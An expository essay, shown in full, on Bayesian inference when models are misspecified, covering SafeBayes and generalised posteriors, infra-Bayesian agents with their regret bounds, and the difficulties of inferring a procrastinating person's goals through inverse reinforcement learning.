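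A rough calculation suggests why the comparison favors the complex model. Fitting $p$ useless inputs to $m$ noisy points removes about a fraction $p/m$ of the squared error. Suppose the flat-line version with separate inputs has 100 observations, 50 of them easy. All inputs are zero at the easy points, so the coefficients don't affect the fit there. A model with 45 useless inputs has only 50 noisy points to fit, and removes about 90% of the squared error. Its estimate of the noise variance falls to a tenth. Since the model uses that one variance for all 100 points, the log-likelihood rises by $50\log 10\approx115$. BIC, which roughly approximates a Bayesian comparison of models, subtracts $\tfrac12\log n$ per coefficient, or 104 for 45, so it favors the complex model.

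If all 100 points were noisy, the same 45 inputs would remove only 45% of the squared error, so the gain would be 30 while the penalty would still be 104. The flat line also scores better with 200 observations, half of them easy, if there are only 50 inputs to choose from. All 50 together can only halve the error, which gives a gain of 69 and a penalty of 132. This is consistent with the experiment, where the regression recovers, and recovers later when there are more inputs.

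Grünwald and van Ommen think the regression might never recover if there were infinitely many inputs, but they stress that they have no proof, only a pattern across finite experiments. In 2007, Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved that Bayesian inference can fail permanently in this way on a more artificial classification problem.

### A mixture that beats all its members

The squared error in the experiment was three times too high. This is puzzling because a Bayesian's averaged predictions have a total log-loss not much above that of the best member of the hypothesis class, even when every member is wrong, and for any member of the class, a low log-loss also implies a low squared error.

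The averaged prediction is not in the hypothesis class. With $\sigma_0^2=1$, the best member predicts zero with variance $\tfrac12$ and has an expected log-loss of 1.07. Suppose we instead average a set of curves that all pass through zero at the easy points and spread out elsewhere, each with an assumed noise variance of 0.1. Away from the easy points, the curves scatter with variance 0.9 around an average curve, which is itself wrong by 1 in mean square. Although every curve assumes constant noise, the averaged prediction has variance 0.1 at the easy points, where the curves agree, and variance 1 elsewhere.

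| Predictor | Expected log-loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| Average of the bundle | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Typical curve in the bundle | 7.02 | 1.45 |

The average's confidence at the easy points improves its total log-loss more than its errors at the ordinary points worsen it. It therefore beats the best member on log-loss, even though its squared error is twice as large and the members it averages do terribly on both measures. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because log-loss is also the length of the code needed to store the data, and the average compresses the data better than any single member can. In their experiment, hypercompression lasted until about the hundredth observation.

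Hypercompression requires a hypothesis class that isn't closed under averaging. Averaging a 40% rain forecast and an 80% rain forecast gives a 60% forecast, which is already in the class, so no mixture can beat the best member. But the average of two normal distributions with different means is never normal, and can have two peaks. For a regression model, closure depends on the predicted distributions, so the model may not be closed even if the average of two of its curves is another of its curves.

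The data show signs of misspecification. If the model and prior were right, the mixture would beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by $K$ or more units of log-loss with probability at most $e^{-K}$. In one run, the mixture was so far ahead after about 90 observations that this probability was below $e^{-30}$, or one in ten trillion. The posterior alone doesn't reveal the problem, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the model with each other.

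### Weakening the evidence

Grünwald and van Ommen keep the model and change the update. The *generalised posterior* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the *learning rate*:

$$\pi(\theta\mid z^n,\eta)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^\eta,$$

where $z^n$ stands for the first $n$ observations. With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the prior never changes. Values in between make the data count for less relative to the prior, so a complicated curve needs more evidence to overcome its low prior probability.

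That sounds like a fudge, but Grünwald and van Ommen found a neat justification. Let $f^*$ be the true density and $\tilde\theta$ the pseudo-true parameter, and define a new model with densities

$$f^{(\eta)}(x,y\mid\theta)=f^*(x,y)\left(\frac{f(y\mid x,\theta)}{f(y\mid x,\tilde\theta)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

At $\theta=\tilde\theta$ the ratio is 1 and the density is the true density $f^*$, so this model is correct. Writing the model down requires knowing $f^*$, but both $f^*$ and the denominator cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving the generalised posterior. If $\eta$ is small enough that every one of these densities integrates to at most 1, the usual theorems for correct models apply, and the posterior must concentrate on the pseudo-true parameter.

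For the coin-toss data, it is possible to work out how small $\eta$ must be if the noise variance stays at its pseudo-true value, $\sigma_0^2/2$. For a curve that misses the truth by $m$ at some ordinary input, the integral over $y$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta(2\eta-1)\,m^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right),$$

with the density of the input as the constant of proportionality. The exponential is at most 1 when $\eta\le\tfrac12$. This makes sense, because raising a normal density to the power $\tfrac12$ doubles its variance, which restores the correct noise level at the ordinary points. Those are the only points that bear on the shape of the curve. Wu and Martin give the same rule for estimating a mean when the model has the wrong variance: the ideal learning rate is the assumed variance divided by the true one.

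In practice nobody knows the ideal rate, so it has to come from the data. The natural Bayesian approach would be to choose the $\eta$ whose averaged predictions have the lowest log-loss. It fails here because hypercompression makes that loss look good for $\eta$ near 1. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* method changes the order of two operations. It takes the log-loss of each member and then averages, where the usual approach averages the predictions and then takes the log-loss:

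$$\hat\eta=\arg\min_\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi(\cdot\mid z^{i-1},\eta)}\big[-\log f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big].$$

For each candidate $\eta$, the algorithm goes through the data in order. At each step, it computes the generalised posterior from the observations so far and calculates the expected log-loss on the next observation for a member drawn at random from that posterior. It then adds up the losses for each candidate and selects the one with the lowest total. In the bundle example, the loss would be 0.84 under the usual approach and 7.02 under SafeBayes, so the bundle no longer looks better than the flat line.

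In the main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 values of $\eta$ between 1 and $1/256$. With 100 observations, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 on most runs, a little below the theoretical limit of $\tfrac12$, and it also chose about 0.4 in their polynomial illustration. When the model was wrong, SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayesian inference, but it needed about twice as many observations to reach the same squared error as it did with a correct model. This is about what one would expect when half of the points carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually slightly worse than standard Bayes, though it was better in one regression whose prior allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones.

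A smaller $\eta$ slows learning by a factor of roughly $1/\eta$. Grünwald and van Ommen mention other drawbacks in their supplementary material. The $\eta$ that SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data, even if the order is meaningless. The proof that SafeBayes finds a good $\eta$ assumes that the densities any two members of the class give to an outcome differ by at most a fixed factor, and normal regression violates this. The proof also covers only a posterior averaged over all the sample sizes so far, and Grünwald and van Ommen call relying on the proof elsewhere "a leap of faith".

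### How often this happens

Half of the points in the experiment are exact copies of each other, which an analyst would easily notice. Grünwald and van Ommen call the set-up "evilly chosen". In 2014 they wrote that anyone who looked at these data would probably have picked a better model, and that whether anything similar happens with real data needed further study. They worried about milder versions that would be harder to spot. When they gave these easy points a small variance, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale.

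By 2017, Rianne de Heide had fitted regressions to two real data sets, daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London. Grünwald and van Ommen report that in both, the noise appeared to vary with the input, standard Bayesian inference overfitted, and SafeBayes did substantially better. They describe this as a preliminary report. It shows that the problem isn't limited to simulated data, but two data sets are too few to show how common it is.

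An analyst trying to understand the data may not want the repaired posterior. If a learning rate well below 1 predicts better, something in the model is wrong, and Grünwald and van Ommen suggest using SafeBayes in such cases mainly as a check. For the coin-toss data, the obvious response is to use a model in which the noise can vary.

### Learning rates for honest intervals

Many statisticians instead use the learning rate to correct the spread of the posterior. In the clinic example, the true variance of the estimated rate was three times what the Poisson model implied. A learning rate of $\tfrac13$ triples the posterior variance, which makes the posterior about 1.7 times as wide and restores coverage to about 95%. The centre of the posterior barely moves in a large sample, so the clinic still gets the wrong answer about days without calls.

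Wu and Martin compared four ways to choose the rate for this purpose, including SafeBayes. Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker's method matches the expected information gain to what it would be if the model were true. Simon Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's spread to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin's method, *generalised posterior calibration*, targets coverage directly. It resamples the data many times, computes a credible region from each resample, and counts how often the region contains the original estimate. It raises $\eta$ to narrow the regions if they contain the estimate too often, and lowers $\eta$ to widen them if they contain it too rarely.

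All four methods worked when the misspecification was mild. In one regression, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 at low values of one input and 1 at high values. Only generalised posterior calibration reached 95% coverage there, and some of the others fell well short with small samples. With heavy-tailed noise, all four came close to 95%. All four failed in a logistic regression whose assumed curve was badly wrong.

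Wu and Martin prefer calibration, though they note that it still has no formal proof, and they judged the methods mainly on coverage, which is what calibration is designed to achieve. Their comparison also provides little evidence about the problem SafeBayes was built for. The linear regressions had four coefficients and at least 100 observations, so the posterior could not shift toward complex models, and the estimates were about equally accurate whichever method set the learning rate. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, however, the learning rate changes the fitted curve.

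A single learning rate also can't correct every parameter. In the regression on homelessness in Los Angeles, the textbook standard error was too small for industrial property and too large for median income. Correcting the first takes a learning rate of about 0.3, and correcting the second about 3. Jewson describes newer methods that adjust the shape of the posterior directly so that its covariance matches the sandwich covariance for all parameters.

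### Updating on a different loss

No learning rate helps if the pseudo-true parameter is the wrong thing to estimate. In 2016, Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed an update that lets the analyst choose the target. They start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\log p(y;\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

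The first term measures fit to the data and the second measures distance from the prior. Nothing in this formula requires the model to be true. Replacing the log-loss with any other loss $\ell$ gives

$$\pi_\ell(\theta\mid y)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\exp\{-w\,\ell(y,\theta)\},$$

where $w$ plays the role of the learning rate. Updating on half of the data and then on the other half gives the same result as updating on everything at once, a property that Bissiri and colleagues require of any reasonable update.

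The failed logistic regression was meant to find the smallest measured improvement at which patients tend to say that a treatment helped. Wu and Martin replaced the logistic model with a loss, the share of patients that a given threshold misclassifies. Coverage was 95% at every sample size when they set the learning rate by calibration, but it was too low, sometimes severely, when they used SafeBayes.

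The new target is designed to fit only the quantity that the loss penalises. Suppose the clinic keeps the Poisson family but penalises only errors in the chance of a day without calls, using the loss $(\mathbf 1\{y=0\}-e^{-\lambda})^2$. With enough data, it estimates this chance correctly at 15.5%, but it also estimates a rate of 1.86 calls a day when the true mean is 4. The analyst has to know in advance which quantity matters and find a loss that depends on it. The scale of the loss is also arbitrary. Doubling it leaves the target unchanged but makes the posterior narrower, so $w$ needs calibrating before the intervals can be interpreted.

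*Robust divergences* are a family of losses for a more specific fault, a target that a few extreme observations can drag away. The log-loss of an observation grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. A popular substitute, the $\beta$-divergence, uses

$$\ell_\beta(y,\theta)=-\frac1\beta\,p(y;\theta)^\beta+\frac{1}{1+\beta}\int p(z;\theta)^{1+\beta}\,dz$$

with $\beta>0$, and approaches the log-loss (up to a constant) as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Under a normal model with variance 1, a point ten standard deviations from the centre has a log-loss 50 units higher than a point at the centre. With $\beta=0.5$, the difference can never exceed 1.26.

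This protection makes the estimate somewhat less precise when the model is correct, and someone has to choose $\beta$. It can also make things worse, as it does for the coin-toss data, where in-liers cause the problem. For any $\beta$, the expected loss of the flat line falls without limit as the assumed noise variance shrinks to zero, which amounts to treating every ordinary point as an outlier.

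*Coarsened posteriors*, which Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed in a 2018 paper, return to the problem of spread. Bayes' rule conditions on having observed exactly these data. Miller and Dunson condition on the model's having produced data close to these, since a slightly wrong model can't be expected to match exactly. If KL divergence measures closeness and the tolerance is random, with an exponential distribution of mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately

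$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i;\theta)^{\alpha/(\alpha+n)}.$$

This is a generalised posterior whose learning rate falls as data accumulate, so that $n$ observations never count for more than $\alpha$ observations would. With $\alpha=100$, the forecaster who uses one chance of rain for the whole year will still have a posterior standard deviation of about 5 percentage points after centuries of records. That is more sensible than near-certainty about a figure that is wrong every day. But the posterior still centres on 60%, and if the model is correct, the extra records should have narrowed it further. The analyst also has to judge how wrong the model is likely to be to set $\alpha$.

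### Keeping the mixture

All of these updates give each parameter a score of its own, so with a fixed learning rate they normally end up at one best parameter. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025), McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues argue that this is the wrong outcome when no single parameter describes the data. Their posterior scores the averaged prediction instead. Write $P_Q=\int P_\theta\,dQ(\theta)$ for the prediction obtained by averaging the model over a distribution $Q$, and let $\Pi$ be the prior. With log-loss as the score, the predictively oriented posterior is the $Q$ that minimises

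$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log P_Q(x_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}.$$

Standard Bayes uses the same formula as the new posterior, except that the average is outside the logarithm. Both posteriors concentrate on the same parameter when the model is correct, but the new one can stay spread out when the model is wrong, no matter how much data arrive.

For the clinic's calls, a standard posterior for the Poisson rate concentrates around 4 and gives a 1.8% chance of a day without calls. A predictively oriented posterior, with enough data, puts half of its weight near 1.17 and half near 6.83. Averaging the predictions over this posterior then matches the true process exactly and gives a 15.5% chance of a day without calls, even though nobody recorded that there were two kinds of day.

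This corrects poor prediction, and McLatchie and colleagues prove that their posterior predicts better than both standard and generalised Bayesian posteriors when the model is wrong. Some of its drawbacks are practical. It has no explicit formula even for simple models, so computing it requires a special sampling algorithm. It is also hard to update when a new observation arrives, because the updated posterior can't be worked out from the old posterior and the new observation alone.

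The weights also have a different meaning here. A weight of one half on 1.17 means that this rate describes about half of the days, not that it has an even chance of being the true rate. For the coin-toss data, scoring the average by log-loss favors the kind of fanned-out bundle that SafeBayes is designed to reject. With enough data and inputs, the average of the bundle could predict very well even if hardly any curve in it resembled the flat line. That is acceptable if someone only needs forecasts, but not if they want to know the curve itself.

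## Agents that reason with sets of distributions

Using a model in which the noise can vary is an obvious fix for the misspecification in Grünwald and van Ommen's coin-toss regression. An agent acting in a world larger than itself may have no such fix, because any model it can compute with is simpler than the world. The world may also contain other agents at least as complicated as the agent itself.

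*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the difficulty with two players in a known game. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$ and wants a strategy that does well against everything in $H$. But a strategy that can learn to handle all of $H$ may not belong to $H$, and if both players use strategies outside $H$, each is wrong about the other. Finding a natural class that avoids this, so that every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, is still an open problem. The main attempts use *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Vanessa Kosoy called this approach fragile in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), because the players must agree in advance on the oracle and the prior.

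In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed *infra-Bayesianism* for such cases in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so an agent can make predictions about the parts of the world it understands and leave the rest open.

### What a mixture still guarantees

Even when every hypothesis is false, an ordinary Bayesian's total log-loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight $w$ by at most $\ln(1/w)$. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the excess is at most 13.8 nats, or an average of 0.0014 per prediction over 10,000 predictions.

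This bound compares the Bayesian only with the hypotheses in the class, which may all be poor. Brittany Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a Bayesian who believes that a coin has some fixed bias and watches it alternate between heads and tails. The estimated chance of heads converges to one half, which is the best answer in the class. The log-loss stays near 0.69 per toss, no better than guessing, even though a person would spot the pattern in seconds.

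The bound also covers only the data the agent sees, which depend on its actions. Suppose that one button always pays 1 and another always pays 10, but under every hypothesis in the agent's class the second button pays nothing. The agent then presses the first button forever. All of its predictions come true, so its log-loss is zero, but it earns 9 less on every press than it could have.

### Even bits that are always zero

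Kosoy's main example in the interview is an endless sequence of bits in which the even bits follow a simple rule, such as always being 0, and the odd bits follow no pattern that the agent can represent.

A Bayesian has two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. Under $A$, even bits are always 0 and each odd bit is 0 with probability 99%. Under $B$, every bit is a fair coin toss. If the even bits are all 0 but half of the odd bits are 1, $A$'s log-loss averages 2.31 per pair of bits, all of it from overconfidence about the odd bits, while $B$'s averages 1.39. After 100 pairs, the odds favour $B$ by about $10^{40}$ to one, so the Bayesian gives the next even bit a 50% chance of being 0, despite having seen 100 zeros out of 100. A generalised posterior would only delay this, since $B$ has the lower log-loss at any learning rate.

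Now the agent can bet on each bit or abstain, winning 1 for a correct bet and losing 2 for a wrong one. An agent that believes $B$ expects to lose 0.5 on any bet, so it always abstains and misses a guaranteed gain of 1 on every even bit.

The natural repair is to add a hypothesis $C$, under which even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. Its log-loss is 0.69 per pair, so it beats the other hypotheses, and the agent starts betting on the even bits. But $C$ still assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. A bookmaker who can predict them could offer the agent a special bet on each one, always on the losing side, that pays 1.1 for a win and costs 1 for a loss. An agent that believes $C$ values each bet at $+0.05$, accepts them all, and loses everything it gains on the even bits. If no hypothesis in its class links the offers to the bits, the agent never learns to refuse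 them.

Kosoy argues that some version of this problem affects any Bayesian with limited computing power. Such an agent can only work with hypotheses of limited complexity, so it assigns probability one to the whole world being that simple. Averaging over more distributions doesn't help, because the average is another distribution with definite predictions for every bit.

Very rich priors do better than the two-hypothesis example suggests, at least at prediction. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture over every computable distribution. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that a normalised version eventually predicts the even bits correctly, whatever the odd bits are. They left open whether this holds when the rule for the even bits involves chance, for example if each is 0 with probability 80%. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*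 (2026) proves that a variant with access to a reflective oracle also learns such rules, but the question remains open for the ordinary version. As *The New AI* points out, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no real agent can run it.

### Choosing by the worst case in a set

An infra-Bayesian can represent the rule about even bits as the set

$$\Psi=\{P:\ P(x_{2k}=0)=1\ \text{for every }k\}.$$

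It contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0, including ones whose odd bits no computer could generate. The set is convex, meaning that any average of two members is also a member. The agent attaches no probabilities to the members, an attitude that economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. It values each action by its worst expected result over the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{P\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_P[f],$$

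and takes the action for which this value is highest. This is the *maximin* rule.

In the betting game, a bet on 0 at an even position is worth 1 under every member of $\Psi$. At an odd position, every bet loses under some member, so the worst case is $-2$ for betting on either side and $-1$ for taking the bookmaker's offer, while abstaining is worth 0. The agent therefore bets on the even bits, abstains on the odd ones, and gains 1 per pair, whoever offers the bets.

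An agent that doesn't know the rule in advance can hold many sets $\Psi_i$, each with a prior weight $w_i$, and choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in\Psi_i}\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is its total reward. It averages across hypotheses like any Bayesian and assumes the worst only within each one. If every set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian decision-making.

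Updating such beliefs takes more than applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set. Suppose that an agent must choose between $a$ and $b$ if a light comes on. Its set contains two distributions and their averages, and under all of them the light has a 50% chance of coming on. The expected rewards are:

| | Light off | Light on, choose $a$ | Light on, choose $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $P_1$ | 0 | 10 | 4 |
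| Under $P_2$ | 20 | 2 | 4 |

Before the agent sees the light, planning to choose $a$ is worth 5 under $P_1$ and 11 under $P_2$, and planning to choose $b$ is worth 2 and 12. The worst cases are 5 and 2, so the agent plans to choose $a$. When the light comes on, the "off" column no longer matters. The worst cases become 2 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, so the agent switches to $b$ although nothing unexpected has happened.

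Kosoy and Appel solve this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution: a scale for the probability of what the agent has observed, and an offset for the value of what might have happened instead. Here both scales are 0.5, and the offsets are 0 for $P_1$ and 10 for $P_2$. After the light comes on, the worst cases are still 5 and 2, so the agent sticks to its plan.

### How quickly such an agent can learn

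Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, state formally what it means to learn in this setting. A model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a closed convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The model is true if, after any history, the actual distribution lies in $M(a)$. The environment may change over time and react to what the agent has done. The guaranteed value of an action is $f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r(a,o)]$, where $r(a,o)$ is the reward for action $a$ and observation $o$. Regret over $T$ rounds is the largest possible value of

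$$T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big]$$

in any environment for which $M$ is true. The benchmark is therefore what someone who knew $M$, and nothing else, could guarantee. It is a lower bar than the best action for the actual environment.

For a broad class of problems, the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy proved this for a generalisation of *linear bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action whose average payoff is a linear function of the action. Appel and Kosoy improved the constants and proved a $\sqrt T$ bound for reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where the earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound on regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

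These results left open whether any algorithm could achieve such regret in reasonable computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case where actions and outcomes each fill a ball and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. Where the equations don't determine the outcome, an adversary chooses it. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that summarises the combinations of action and outcome seen so far. It plays the action with the best worst case, with a penalty for outcomes that fit the ellipsoid badly. When the average outcome strays too far, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. This happens only about $\log T$ times, so surprises add little to the total regret. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for a simpler version, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt T$.

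The special case is narrow. If the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the actions can fill a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

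### The price of caution

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems. In one test, an agent chooses between two arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky.

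In one experiment, 99% of worlds were risky, but a Bayesian agent's prior put the figure at 1%. The Bayesian's median regret was 610, and the infra-Bayesian's was 9.6. A Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian approach protects against a bad prior, but it doesn't test misspecification, because the Bayesian's hypothesis class included the risky worlds.

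When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world, so the infra-Bayesian typically pulled it 99 times and the Bayesian once. The infra-Bayesian could not rule out the trap, however many good results it observed.

*Learning Against Nature* (2026) notes the same problem in economics, where maximin learners can learn nothing because the worst interpretation of a signal is often that it carries no information. The paper instead has the learner minimise its largest possible regret.

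One reply, in the online discussion *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, is that planning for the worst is simply a way to prove a lower bound on what an agent will achieve. A more practical reply is to give the agent more hypotheses. Several models can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. Suppose that each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 90%, whatever came before. If the agent's class includes a set that captures this, a bet on 1 is worth at least 0.7, and the agent will learn to make it. Caution then reduces what the agent earns only where it has no hypothesis that would justify the risk, as with the trap.

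A low-regret agent may also fail to learn the pattern that motivated the theory. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* considers an agent that guesses the bits of a sequence with 0 at every position divisible by a square number other than 1, and 1 everywhere else. Every fourth bit is 0, so an agent that always guesses 1 gets all of those bits wrong. It still gets about 61% of the sequence right, which is more than the rule about fourth bits guarantees by itself. The regret bound allows this behaviour because it covers only the total score. Kosoy responds that the total is what matters, and that a wrong guess on one bit might make others easier to guess.

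### The truth must still lie in one of the sets

Infra-Bayesianism relaxes realizability. Kosoy and Pathak state that the class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis need only describe part of the world. If each even bit is 0 with probability 99%, the set $\Psi$ is false, and the first 1 at an even position refutes it. The regret bounds then give no guarantee unless the class contains another set that is true.

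A wider set is more likely to contain the true process but guarantees less. In the betting game, a bet on 0 has an expected value of $3p-2$ when the chance of a 0 is $p$. A set that requires only $p\ge0.95$ at even positions contains the true process and guarantees an expected value of at least 0.85 per bet at those positions. A set that requires $p\ge0.6$ is safer, but its worst case is $-0.2$, so an agent with only that set would never bet. The set of all distributions always contains the true process, but it guarantees nothing beyond what the agent could get by abstaining.

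Proponents argue that a true partial description is much easier to find than a true complete one. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move when it pushes them, but can only narrow down what the people around it will do. That is plausible for pushing objects, but someone still has to choose sets of distributions wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful, and the regret bounds take that choice as given.

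## Inferring the goals of a person who procrastinates

An agent in the betting game sees whether each bet wins or loses, so it can tell how well it is doing. Someone inferring another person's goals gets no such feedback, because the goals never appear in the data. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans examine what happens to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when its model of the person is wrong.

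### Nine days of waiting

The main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After day nine she can no longer get the reward. An IRL algorithm uses her choices to estimate $R$, which represents how much she cares about the task. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

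In the "Optimal" model, Alice makes the best choice apart from some unknown amount of random noise. If $R$ is well above 1, a perfectly optimal person works on day one, since waiting only shrinks the reward. If $R$ is below 1, she never works. Each day of relaxing is therefore evidence that $R$ is small, and after six days the model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the estimate of $R$ jumps back to roughly where it started.

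A stripped-down calculation shows why. Suppose there are even odds that Alice cares, and even odds that she is either perfectly optimal or tosses a coin each day to decide whether to work. Six days of relaxing rule out an optimal Alice who cares. An optimal Alice who doesn't care would relax on all six days for certain, and a coin-tossing Alice would do so with probability $\frac1{64}$, whether she cares or not. The probability that she cares is now

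$$\frac{1/64}{1+1/64+1/64}=\frac1{66}\approx1.5\%.$$

Alice's work on day nine rules out the hypothesis that she is optimal and doesn't care. The only hypotheses left are those in which she decides by coin toss, whatever she wants. The probability that she cares therefore returns to 50%, even though she met her deadline.

The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a cost or reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Take $k=1$ and $R=2.6$, with the reward arriving the day after the work. Working today is worth $-1+\frac{2.6}{2}=0.30$ to Alice, but planning to work tomorrow is worth $-\frac12+\frac{2.6}{3}=0.37$. She puts the task off, and the next day she faces the same comparison. On day nine she can no longer postpone it, and she works because 0.30 is more than the 0 she would get from never doing the task. With ordinary exponential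 discounting, planning to work tomorrow is worth $\gamma$ times as much as working today, so anyone willing to do the task would start at once.

Steinhardt and Evans found that this model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. The simplified calculation gives a similar result with a 10% prior probability that Alice is a procrastinator, who leaves the task until the last day if she cares about it and never does it otherwise. The remaining 90% is split evenly between the optimal and coin-tossing types. After six days of relaxing, the probability that she cares is 16% instead of 1.5%. After she finishes the task, it is 99%.

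### Errors about options, information and plans

Besides getting a person's procrastination wrong, an algorithm may treat an action as available when the person could not have taken it. For example, a commuter who uses a wheelchair may drive to work because the railway station has no lift. A model that lists the train as an option will infer that she dislikes trains, and each trip by car will strengthen that inference.

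Even what counts as an action can be unclear. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence about the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show. If the algorithm uses standard software to label actions, whether the blow counts as an action is fixed before the inference begins.

People also act on what they know. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Forgetting is harder to model, since people remember some things and not others for no obvious reason. An algorithm that observes someone repeatedly forgetting a password might infer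 that they like resetting it.

Finally, a person's plan can last longer than the period the data covers. A student might read course notes online most days, pass an exam and get an internship as a result. The website's logs will include the reading but probably not the exam or the internship. Much of the available data also covers many people for a short time each, which makes individual plans hard to reconstruct. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to polling. If a candidate's support rises by two points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left. Similarly, two people doing different things on the same day may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

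### Ninety-nine dull days

Even a complete record can favour the wrong goal, as in the earlier example of 99 boring days spent on a goal reached on day 100. Log-loss lets us calculate how small an error can make the correct goal score worse than a wrong one.

Suppose one model says that the person enjoys dull tasks, and gives a 99% chance of dull work each day. It is right 99 times and badly wrong once, so its total log-loss is

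$$-99\ln0.99-\ln0.01=0.995+4.605=5.60\text{ nats}.$$

A model with the right goal that gives each observed action probability $q$ has a loss of $-100\ln q$, which exceeds 5.60 whenever $q$ is below about 94.6%. The goal model can therefore lose just by assigning slightly too little probability to what the person does on an ordinary day.

At $q=94\%$, its loss is 6.19. The gap of 0.59 is weak evidence from one person, but after observing ten such people, a Bayesian who began with even odds would favour the wrong model by about 355 to one. At $q=90\%$, observing one person is enough to bring the odds to 139 to one.

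Longer plans leave less room for error in the goal model. If the goal takes 1,000 days and the enjoyment model gives dull work a 99.9% chance each day, the goal model must give the observed actions a probability above 99.2%.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner could concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. On day 100, the goal model assigns the person's action a probability of 94% and the enjoyment model assigns it 1%, so a learner that scored only that day would choose the goal model. But somebody has to know which day to score, which requires some idea of what the goal is.

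### Writing the bias into the model

The obvious remedy is to describe the person more realistically. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Each hypothesis specifies what the person wants, what they believe about the world, how noisy their choices are, and whether and how steeply they discount hyperbolically. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a])$, where $\alpha$ sets the noise and

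$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

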